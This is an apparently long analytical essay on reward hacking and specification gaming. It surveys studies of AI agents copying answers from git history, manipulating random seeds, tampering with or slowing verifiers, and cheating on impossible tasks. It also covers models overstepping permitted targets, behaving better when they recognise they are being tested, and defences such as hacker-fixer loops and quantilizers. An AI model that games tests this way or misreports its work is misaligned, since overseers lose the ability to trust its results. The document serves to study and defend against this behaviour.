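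## Whether more capable systems exploit their specifications more often, and in new ways

If the argument from search is right, each new model will exploit its specification more often than the last, and in ways nobody has seen before, whereas the argument from intent implies that exploits will become rarer. Researchers have counted exploits in dozens of models, and the results are mixed, partly because an exploit rate measures several things at once.

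### Openings, ability and inclination

For a system to use an exploit, the task must contain an opening, the system must find it, and the system must then use it. An *opening* is any flaw that makes an exploit possible, such as an answer file within the system's reach. As a formula,

exploit rate = P(opening) × P(finds it, given an opening) × P(uses it, given that it finds it).

The search argument concerns the middle term, the system's ability, and predicts that it grows. The intent argument concerns the last term, its inclination, and predicts that it falls. The first term depends on whoever built the task. Some invented numbers show how easily the three get mixed up:

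| | Tasks with an opening | Openings the model finds | Found openings it uses | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| Newer model | 50% | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| Newer model, better-built tasks | 5% | 80% | 20% | 0.8% |

Both arguments are right between the first two rows, and the exploit rate doesn't change. Between the second and third rows, the rate falls tenfold even though the model is the same. The gap between o3's exploit rates on METR's two suites may have had a similar cause.

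A model's ability to find exploits is also hard to separate in practice from its inclination to use them. A model that isn't inclined to take shortcuts may never look for one, and will then seem unable to find any. A model that can easily do the task as intended has less to gain from an exploit, so it may exploit less often without being any more inclined to follow the designer's wishes.

### Agents that knew nothing about intent

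In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the search argument. They trained reinforcement learning agents in simulated environments on proxy rewards, which differed from the true rewards the researchers wanted the agents to earn. They made the agents more capable by giving them larger networks, finer control over their actions, less noisy observations and longer training. The more capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one.

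One of the environments simulated cars joining a busy highway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let the car merge, but those with larger networks stopped it before it could join, so that the traffic already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, even though the stopped car never completed its journey.

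The switch from merging to stopping was abrupt, and Pan and colleagues found other cases in which the true reward dropped sharply at some threshold of capability. A designer who tests a small model therefore can't safely assume that a larger one will behave in roughly the same way.

But these agents had no representation of what their designers wanted. They used any exploit they found that raised their score, so their inclination to exploit was always at its maximum and only their ability could vary. The experiment is good evidence for the search argument in agents of this kind, but it doesn't test the intent argument. Language models are a harder case because they can represent the designer's intent, and the two that Gao and colleagues compared were too weak to settle the question.

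### Exploit rates across model releases

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, gives the most detailed recent count. It covers 3,810 runs in which AI agents had passed a task, drawn from five benchmarks and 29 combinations of model and benchmark. Language models read each run and classified the pass as legitimate, unearned, or unearned because of a confirmed violation. A violation required evidence that the agent had a concrete way around the task, that it knowingly chose to use it, and that doing so affected the grade or was meant to.

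This is stricter than the definition of an exploit used so far, which also includes broken programs that happen to pass their tests. To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges matched them on all 31. This suggests the judges are reliable in clear cases, but it gives little evidence about the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed.

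Most of the violations came from SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to fix bugs or add features in real open-source projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project, before its developers wrote the solution. In the version of the benchmark that Luo and colleagues studied, some tasks still contained the project's later history in git, the software that records every change. An agent could find the solution in that history and copy it. In one run, GPT-5.6 did this with the automation tool Ansible and submitted code that matched the original almost line for line.

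Luo and colleagues calculated each exploit rate below as the share of tasks on which at least one passing run contained a violation. For each company, they included only tasks that both of its earlier models had passed, and the newest model's rate covers only the ones it also passed. The other columns cover every task each model tried.

| Model | Exploit rate on matched tasks | Tasks tried | Passed | Passed with a violation | Otherwise unearned | Passed legitimately |
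|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% (12 of 49) | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% (36 of 49) | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% (4 of 36) | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2% (2 of 104) | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% (71 of 104) | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% (0 of 96) | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

The rise is probably real, at least for Anthropic's models. Opus 4.7 had a lower violation rate than Fable 5, even though it had three attempts at each task instead of one and so had more chances to commit a violation.

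Most surprisingly, the right-hand column of the table shows that GPT-5.6 Sol passed fewer than half as many tasks legitimately as the older GPT-5.1 Codex. There were 70 tasks on which only the newer model had a violation, and GPT-5.1 Codex must have passed at least 41 of them legitimately. The newer model very likely could have done the same, so it seems to have looked up answers it didn't need, perhaps because looking them up took only a few commands. A stronger habit of looking for existing solutions would explain this, and so would easier access to them. Greater ability doesn't explain it well, since reading a project's history is routine for a coding agent and GPT-5.1 Codex could presumably have done it too.

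The rates then fell, although the newest models were no weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes it as the company's most capable model at its release in September. Part of the fall comes from counting only the tasks that a model passes. If a model gives up an exploit and then fails the task, that task no longer counts towards its rate. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 matched tasks, and Fable 5 had used exploits on 12 of those. But on the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 had a rate of 67 percent against 11 percent for Fable 5.1, so this effect accounts for only about 7 points of the 62-percentage-point fall.

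Luo and colleagues still do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. They used existing runs with settings that were not uniform, so one model may have had access to the later history or the internet while another did not. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer lookups of reference solutions, which a change of settings would affect. Across the five benchmarks, these violations fell from 33 to 7 between the two Fable models and from 84 to 1 between the two latest OpenAI models. Fable 5.1's seven cases show that it still had access to at least some solutions. GPT-6 Astra has only one case, so its zero on SWE-bench Pro could reflect either restraint or blocked access.

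The pattern is much weaker on the other benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro accounts for 138 of the study's 196 tasks with violations. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, OpenAI's rate rose from 1 percent to 13 percent and then fell to zero. Anthropic's moved between 1 and 4 percent with no clear trend. On a benchmark for writing software tests, the rate fell from 10 percent for Fable 5 to 2 percent for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5 had three attempts per task and Fable 5.1 had one. If each attempt carried the same independent risk, a rate of 10 percent over three attempts would be about 3.5 percent for one, so the extra attempts would explain most of the drop.

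### Whether the exploits were new

If the search argument is right, more capable systems should also find unfamiliar exploits, and the same study has some evidence that they do. Among the SWE-bench Pro tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed, only the newer model committed a violation on 25, and only the older model did on one. The same comparison between GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol found 70 such tasks for the newer model and one for the older. Luo and colleagues conclude that newer models exploit the same weaknesses more reliably and also reach weaknesses their predecessors did not.

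Yet in the terms of the dispute about blame, many of these exploits were new examples of familiar kinds. The researchers could place most of them in categories they already had. They added some categories over time but never had to change the basic tests for what counts as a violation.

Both halves of that result need some discounting. When only the newer model exploited a task, it usually did so by looking up the answer in the project's history. Those cases are new only in a weak sense, because someone who had seen the trick once could have predicted it on the other tasks. The categories are also broad. One covers any unauthorized use of reference solutions, hidden test expectations or similar data, however the agent got them. New exploits can therefore fit easily into existing categories, and judges who work from a list of known categories may overlook behaviour that fits none of them.

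A run on Terminal-Bench shows more clearly what a new instance can look like. The task was to write a program that wins at Core War, a game in which two programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. GPT-5.6 Sol read the simulator's source code and found that the random starting conditions depended on a checksum of the competing programs. It added a number to its program that had no effect on how the program fought, tried different values, and kept one that gave it favourable starts. In the results that Luo and colleagues quote, its wins against one opponent ranged from 23 to 40 in 100 battles, depending on the value.

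A designer would have needed unusual foresight to describe that exploit beforehand. But the study classes it as a loophole in the rules as coded, and many programmers would recognise the worry that "the agent may tamper with the random seed". As with the boat and the exploding lamp, how foreseeable the exploit was depends on which of these descriptions one uses.

### When a gap in scores means inability

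Some studies find that stronger models exploit less. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest trend. It has coding agents build 30 pieces of software from scratch, whose reference versions range from a data format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents can see tests that check features separately, but not a second set that checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables and grouping the results, while a hidden test requires both in one query.

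Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the difference:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly all the models did about equally well on the visible tests. Stronger models, as measured by a general knowledge exam, did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller. The gap was larger on longer tasks, growing at the 90th percentile by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, but the largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

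This pattern is consistent with the intent argument, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at inferring what the tests are meant to check. But the same pattern would appear if no model ever tried to cheat. Suppose a weak programmer writes a database in which joining and grouping each work alone, but lacks the skill to make them work together. The program passes 98 percent of the visible tests and 60 percent of the hidden ones, which leaves a gap of 38 points without any cheating.

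By the broad definition this is still an exploit, and it matters to a company that relies on the visible tests. But the gap doesn't show whether the agent knew that its program didn't really do the task. In some cases it must have known. One agent was told to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run, and instead produced 2,900 lines that stored the answers to the tests. SpecBench's score counts deliberate exploits and honest failures together, so its downward trend may reflect stronger models' skill more than their restraint.

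The experiment also varied how long the agents searched for a better program. More search did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. This result fits the search argument better than the comparison between models does, because the agent stayed the same and only the amount of search grew.

### Harder tasks bring exploits back

Task difficulty complicates any comparison between models on a fixed set. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on work such as analysing logs and speeding up programs, in an environment with natural shortcuts. Each step had a standard and a hard version. The hard version had more data, tighter limits and extra complications, but the same available exploits. A typical honest solution took 12 actions in the standard version and 23 in the hard one.

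The exploit rate, the share of runs with at least one exploit, rose for all 13 models. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had used no exploits on the standard tasks, reached 1.8 and 1.2 percent. Neither of those two increases is large enough to be significant on its own, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be chance. Thaman attributes the rise to models using an exploit when it is simpler than the honest solution. Rates also jumped when a chain of tasks grew to five steps, the first length at which the agent had to produce something it could not check for itself.

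*Hack-Verifiable Environments* found much the same thing in games. The researchers hid solution files and programming bugs where a model could find them, so software could record each exploit. They made the word game Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two, and made a sliding puzzle and a stacking puzzle harder by adding moves or pieces. The exploit rate rose with difficulty for most models and games.

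They also varied how hard the exploit was to find. At the easiest level, the instructions told the model where the solution was. At the next, the solution was in the model's starting folder among other files, and at the hardest it was encrypted and buried under several layers of folders. Models used the solution less often as it became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, used it every time when told its location, and never at any other level. Both must have been able to list a folder's contents, but they didn't look for the solution themselves. This is difficult to class as a matter of either ability or inclination.

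Skill at the games predicted exploit use poorly. The study gives an average exploit rate and an average win rate without exploits for 12 models. The correlation between the two is about 0.33, and it drops to about 0.08 without the weakest model, Gemma 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1, for example, won 58 and 57 percent of the games they played without exploits, but used exploits in 9.5 and 26 percent of their sessions. Some of these exploits may be harmless curiosity, since the software counts opening a solution file as an exploit and the instructions did not forbid opening one.

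Difficulty may also explain why some tests show no trend. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave models 154 hard programming problems and let them see and edit the tests. They found no significant change in exploit rates over time, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. Nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote the expected answers into its program on four of those, but on only one of the other 145. Gabor and colleagues note that the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so exploits may have moved to harder tasks instead of becoming rarer.

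People give better models harder work, so the rate at which models use exploits can fall on an old benchmark without falling in use. Suppose models use exploits on 1 percent of the tasks that are easy for them and 10 percent of those that are hard. If a fifth of a model's tasks are hard, its overall rate is 2.8 percent. For a better model, all the old tasks are easy, so its rate on an old benchmark drops to 1 percent. If its users then give it new tasks until a fifth of its work is hard again, its rate in use returns to 2.8 percent, but a chart of results on the old benchmark would show only the drop.

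### What training changes

Models of similar ability can differ greatly in how often they use exploits. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of tasks with an exploit rate of zero, while o3 completed 87.9 percent with an exploit rate of 11.8 percent. The most informative pair is DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Their success rates were fairly close, at 78 and 81 percent, but V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent.

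That is a 23-fold difference between models with similar general ability, so the later training probably changed their inclination to exploit specifications. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their training after the initial stage, not only in the use of reinforcement learning.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. The eight test settings included tasks other than coding. In one, a customer service agent could avoid sending its rating link to angry customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. In all four pairs, the trained model used exploits more often than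 the earlier model, by 32 to 170 percent.

Some of that increase must come from greater ability. Before the training, the models sometimes made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to use an exploit at all. The increase was much larger on coding tasks, where it averaged 301 percent, than in other settings, where it averaged 43 percent. The 43 percent figure is probably the better guide to the models' inclination to exploit, because several of the other settings required very little skill. In one multiple-choice test, for example, the instructions told the model which wrong answer would earn the most points.

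The size of the effect depends on the test and the training. DeepSeek's R1, a relative of R1-Zero, exceeded V3 by only 56 percent in these settings. But the direction is the same in both studies, and it is a problem for both arguments. According to the search argument, exploits come from reaching more policies, but here they increased even where finding them took no effort. According to the intent argument, a better reasoner should respect the designer's wishes more, but these reasoners respected them less.

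Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared each model with itself at higher levels of reasoning. All six models had higher exploit rates overall with more reasoning, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model exploited less in at least one setting. More reasoning seems to help a model find an exploit, but also gives it more time to reject one.

Training on a score can override a model's understanding of what a task is for. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a grid version of the boat race, with a circular track, and did not tell them the purpose. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one reward tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out what the track was for and completed laps, scoring nearly perfectly on the hidden measure of progress. Proponents of the intent argument hope for this kind of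 understanding. But when the researchers trained smaller Qwen models directly on the visible reward, the gap between visible and hidden reward widened at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

A model can also look well behaved by mistake. In another grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored highly for not resisting shutdown, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that triggers shutdown for an object to collect and walked into it. A more capable model might have understood the tile and avoided it, so low exploit rates in weaker models don't prove good intentions.

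### What developers report about their newest models

Developers' own figures mostly show newer models exploiting their specifications less often. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which a model faces a hard or impossible task and might go beyond the target it has permission to work on. The test drew on an incident at the AI company Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48 percent of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic has also tested models on impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of them and the earlier Opus 4.6 on 45 percent. When instructed not to cheat, Mythos Preview still cheated on 20 percent and Opus 4.6 on 37.5 percent.

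No model can pass an impossible task honestly, so a lower rate of exploitation can't come from greater skill at the task, as it might in SpecBench. The model either missed the exploit or chose not to use it. Newer models are presumably no worse at finding exploits, so the falling rates are some of the better evidence that developers can make models less inclined to exploit their specifications even as capability grows. This doesn't show that greater capability caused the improvement, because OpenAI and Anthropic both work to train this behaviour out of their models and would have reason to do so whether or not better understanding helps.

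A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a test in which OpenAI tempted its models with a forbidden target. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always reasoned about how it would be graded, and the post criticises OpenAI for not reporting how often that reasoning ended in good behaviour. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to acknowledge that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take into account the company's findings on models' awareness of being evaluated.

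### Which comparisons isolate capability

Comparing one release with the next changes a model's capability, its training and often its test environment all together. The studies that hold more things constant answer narrower questions:

| Comparison | What varied | What stayed the same | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt | Network size, training time and similar | Environment and reward | Often rose, sometimes suddenly |
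| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, longer reasoning | Time to think | Model and tasks | Rose slightly |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, reasoning training | Training, and the ability it brings | Starting model and tasks | Rose by 32 to 170 percent |
| Thaman, DeepSeek models | All later training | Initial training and tasks | 0.6 against 13.9 percent |
| Thaman, hard versions | Amount of honest work | Model and openings | Rose for all 13 models |
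| *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hidden files | Effort needed to find the exploit | Model and game | Fell as the effort rose |
| Luo and colleagues | Model, and possibly the settings | Tasks | Rose, then fell |

The experiments with Pan's agents and with longer reasoning come closest to varying capability alone. Both give some support to the search argument, but the effect in language models is weak. The other controlled comparisons suggest that training, difficulty and access matter more than capability, at least over the range tested so far. So the forecast that each new model will exploit more than the last has already failed, and there is no stronger evidence that understanding alone makes models behave well.

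A better experiment would apply one developer's training method to models of several sizes and test each model on the same kinds of task under three conditions. The first would block every known exploit, so that the success rate measures how well the model can do the task without exploits. The second would allow the model to pass by any means, so that the exploit rate measures its ability to find exploits. The third would use ordinary instructions to measure how often the model exploits the task in normal use. Dividing the third rate by the second would give a rough measure of the model's inclination to use the exploits it can find.

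Suppose a small model finds exploits on 20 percent of tasks and uses them on 10 percent, while a large one finds them on 60 percent and uses them on 12 percent. The exploit rate rises slightly, as the search argument predicts, but inclination, the share of found exploits that the model uses, falls from a half to a fifth, as the intent argument predicts. A chart of exploit rates alone would not show that fall. The researchers would also need to choose tasks on which each model has the same chance of honest success, or the larger one would look better merely because the tasks were easier for it.

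This design has weaknesses. A model with permission to cheat may search harder than usual, so the ratio would also reflect how hard it searches. A model that recognises the experiment may behave unusually well. The hardest problem is that researchers can close or count only the loopholes they know about. They could measure quite accurately how models treat familiar kinds of exploit, but might mistake an unfamiliar kind for honest success in all three conditions.

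## Whether designers can find exploits before the system does

Designers can use search to find exploits too, although the argument from search compares a powerful optimizer with a designer who has only their own imagination. Before training or releasing a system, a designer can have a language model look for exploits in the specification, then fix the ones it finds. The options a designer considers would then grow with the technology, much as the options the optimizer searches do, and it would be harder to excuse a missed exploit by saying that nobody could have listed it.

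### The hacker-fixer loop

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how common exploits were in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work through a computer's command line. They told three leading models to pass each task without doing it. The models saw the instructions but not the verifier's code. A language model then read each passing run to separate exploits from honest solutions. The attacking models found exploits on 323 tasks, or 16 percent, and often found several on the same task. One task was to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. Some runs passed by installing fake software, others by starting a fake process, and others by replacing the program that reports the resolutions, so blocking one exploit would have left the others open.

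So Zhong and colleagues automated the repairs as well, using a loop with three roles:

1. A *hacker* model gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task. Later attempts include a record of the earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop stops.
2. A *fixer* model reads the successful attack and the verifier's code, then edits the verifier to reject the exploit. If it judges that the hacker really did the task, it changes nothing.
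3. A *solver* attempts the task honestly against the edited verifier. If it passes, the repair stays. If it fails, the loop discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The hacker then attacks the repaired verifier, for up to ten rounds. The solver matters because a verifier that rejects everything has no exploits.

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on Terminal-Bench and on KernelBench, which asks models to write fast programs for graphics processors. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, was both hacker and fixer. Stronger models then attacked the results without seeing the verifier. The figures are shares of attempts:

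| | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7's attacks | 61% → 0% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks, with a known exploit as a hint | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that pass | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

The zero success rates are less conclusive than they look, because all the KernelBench tasks share one verifier and the attacks without hints amount to 49 attempts per model on a single task. Zero successes in 49 independent attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 6 percent. The loop's final version of the verifier also rejected every honest solution from both stronger models. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used a fixed reference program as the solver. That program never used the standard method of submitting custom code, so it kept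 passing after the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. They then had the fixer relax two of the defences, which restored the honest pass rate without letting any attacks back in.

Terminal-Bench is probably closer to what most designers face. Its tasks vary widely, and people had devised the hinted exploits, some of which took more ingenuity than the models showed. A few flaws can't be fixed in the verifier. For example, one task asks for a file to be securely overwritten before deletion, but from inside the test environment this looks identical to ordinary deletion.

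### How a weaker model can protect against a stronger one

Gemini 3 Flash could defend against models that would beat it at most things, but it had the advantage that the hacker in the loop could read the verifier's code, while the later attackers could not. KernelBench, for example, scores a program by how much faster it runs than a reference program, so an agent can raise its score by slowing the reference down. Hackers that could read the code used this trick twice on one task, while none of the 49 attempts without the code used it.

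Fixers also put any repair to the shared scoring machinery into a common pool, and the other tasks adopted it. The final verifier for the task that the stronger models attacked contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

Without both advantages, access to the code and shared repairs, a hacker ran out of exploits after two rounds, and the loop classed the verifier as robust. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61 percent of its attempts, the same rate as before. A failure to find exploits can therefore be very weak evidence of robustness if the attacker was weak or poorly informed.

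Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, published a stronger version in October. It first moves the verifier to a separate environment and copies across only the files that it needs to score, so the agent can't tamper with the verifier directly. The loop then runs for up to 15 rounds. Before accepting a repair, it has a model review the change, replays known honest solutions, and has a solver attempt the task afresh. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna did the hardening on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and Claude Opus 5 was among the stronger models that tested the result:

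| Claude Opus 5's attempts | Original | Verifier moved | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with only the task description | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with known exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

This is a real improvement on the earlier loop, especially since it hardly hurt honest attempts. But much of the protection depends on keeping the verifier secret. After hardening on KernelBench, the attacker never succeeded when it had only the task description, but the exploits were still there, and the same attacker succeeded in 81 percent of attempts when it could read the verifier's code. A designer who relies on secrecy must be sure that the agent will never see how it is scored, and on RE-Bench o3 could see the whole scoring function.

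More rounds kept lowering Opus 5's success rate with the code, to 77 percent after two, 73 after five, 67 after ten and 63 after fifteen. Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks and making one repair at the end, which left the rate at 83 percent when the repair had to pass the same checks. Some exploits become visible only when an attacker faces the repaired verifier.

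### The same benchmark under different attackers

*BenchJack* is an auditing tool that attacks a benchmark's whole scoring system instead of one task at a time. Wang, Li and colleagues built it for *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) around eight kinds of flaw they identified in past incidents, such as leaving answers within reach of the agent being tested or trusting test results that the agent could have altered. BenchJack's own coding agent maps how the benchmark produces its scores, looks for these flaws, and builds a working exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits earned nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without completing a single task.

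Because the list came from past incidents, a designer who had followed the field could have known all eight kinds in advance. Knowing the kinds was therefore a practical guide to finding specific instances. Wang and colleagues also turned the list into 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark builders, and answering them costs even less than running the tool.

The number of exploits an audit finds depends heavily on its method. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, Zhong and colleagues count 13 as hackable and Zeng and colleagues count 47, although both papers report the same total of 3,632 successful attacks across their five benchmarks. BenchJack could exploit nearly all 89 because it read the scoring code and targeted infrastructure that every task shares.

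In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found more hackable tasks when the attacker was a stronger model. The audit covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with reference fixes. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a fix that behaved differently from the reference. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4 percent of tasks were hackable, compared with an average of 57.8 percent with the newer Sonnet 5.5. Some of these differences in behavior may be harmless, but the rate also rose, from 8.2 to 21.8 percent, under a stricter criterion that counted only fixes that failed on a case described in the bug report. The tests hadn't changed, so a designer who audited them with Sonnet 4 would have missed much of what a later system could find.

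Counting successful attacks can also overstate the number of exploits. Rajan showed the attacker part of the reference fix to steer it away from that solution. Without that excerpt, 28 of the 91 "exploits" that passed were the correct fix, because solving the task was sometimes the easiest way to pass the test.

These flaws had already affected training. Rajan also examined 873 test-passing runs that developers had used to train an open coding agent, and a model reviewer judged that 6.9 percent contained wrong fixes.

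### When closing one route leaves another open

Finding an exploit is often easier than removing it. After one round of repairs, BenchJack's original exploits stopped working almost everywhere. But when Wang and colleagues ran the tool again on the ten repaired benchmarks, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four. The other six had basic design flaws that small repairs couldn't fix, such as running the agent and the verifier in the same process. On the four better-designed benchmarks, the share fell below 10 percent within three rounds, reaching zero on two of them.

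Yudkowsky's story of the AI that moves from one banned drug to the next applies to some specifications but not others. Whether the designer runs out of repairs before the agent runs out of exploits seems to depend on how well the designer separated the agent from the process that scores it.

Luo and colleagues examined three repairs in detail and showed how such repairs can go wrong. In one task, the agent had copied the solution from a project's history. A configuration field also named the solution, but the software that ran the task did not use that field, so editing it would have had no effect. In another task, three models had fetched the same robot description from different websites. Blocking those sites would have left others available, so the repair had to cut off network access entirely. Each model then had three new attempts, and only one attempt across all the models passed, without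 using an exploit.

In the remaining case, a repair sealed the project history, and replaying the recorded exploit then failed, which would usually count as a fix. But one of seven fresh attempts found a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the same environment. After Luo and colleagues deleted the copy, no further attempt reached the hidden test. They claim only that the information was out of reach for the agents and the number of attempts they tried.

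Models also write bad repairs. In Rajan's audit, 65 of the 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. In one version of the experiment, a model judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. People don't necessarily do better. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, and single attacks still found exploits on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. But the same sort of attack succeeded on only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, so sound verifiers are possible.

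All of this work depends on a verifier. The attacker needs a score to detect success, and someone needs a reference solution or a reliable judge to check whether the success was legitimate. When Heyneman asked his agent to get him into Davos, there was no code to read or test to pass. A designer could still rehearse such requests in a simulated office and have people review what the agent does, but this is slower, and the reviewers can miss things. Auditors who look only for ways to raise the score will also overlook harm that an agent does while passing without cheating.

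### Limiting the search instead

A designer who can't find every exploit can make the system less likely to reach the ones that remain. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a precise method, the *quantilizer*, in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a set of options with probabilities the designer trusts, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top share *q*, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability.

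If only the top 1 percent remains, each surviving option becomes 100 times as likely as it was. In general, writing *D*(*a*) for an option's probability under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantilizer,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*.

Suppose a disastrous act has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution. With *q* at 1 percent, its chance of being chosen is at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in ten thousand, even if it has the highest score, whereas an optimizer that could find it would then choose it every time. The designer needs to know that the base distribution makes the disaster rare, but not what the disaster is.

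The price is a lower score. Suppose that scores under the base distribution follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the disaster would cost 100,000 points that the specification doesn't count:

| Options sampled | Average gain in score | Highest chance of disaster | Highest expected loss | Guaranteed net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
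| Top 10% | 17.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 16.5 |
| Top 1% | 26.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 33.7 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | −66.3 |

The best of a million ordinary options would score about 49, so sampling from the top 1 percent gives up nearly half of the possible gain. Sampling from a smaller top fraction increases risk much faster than it raises the score. A quantilizer also seldom picks good options that people seldom pick, so one that imitated human Go players would rarely play a move like AlphaGo's Move 37.

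Best-of-*n* sampling gives a similar guarantee, since it makes any answer at most *n* times as likely as it was under the original model. Developers can therefore limit a language model's search by drawing fewer samples. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-*n* comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) provides an algorithm for choosing how hard to select, so that selection stops before the true reward falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method that lowers the scores of unusual answers, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on them.

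The weak point of a quantilizer is the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, but then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. *when to use quantilization* partly answers this by arguing that designers may forget to penalize some failures but ought not to forget mistakes they often make themselves. Today's models don't clearly meet that condition. If 1 percent of a model's answers fake the tests and all of them get top marks, the top 1 percent consists entirely of fakes. o3 used exploits in about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, so using o3's own behavior as the trusted distribution would give no protection there.

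The guarantee also assumes that the specification errs by overrating bad options. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if the specification may instead underrate good options without limit, either copying the demonstrations or optimizing fully offers a better guarantee. The guarantee also covers only a single choice. A system that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, has a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. Taylor acknowledged that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. A designer can apply the method to complete plans, which restores the bound for the whole run but leaves much less optimization for each step. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions but assumes that the hidden costs are independent.

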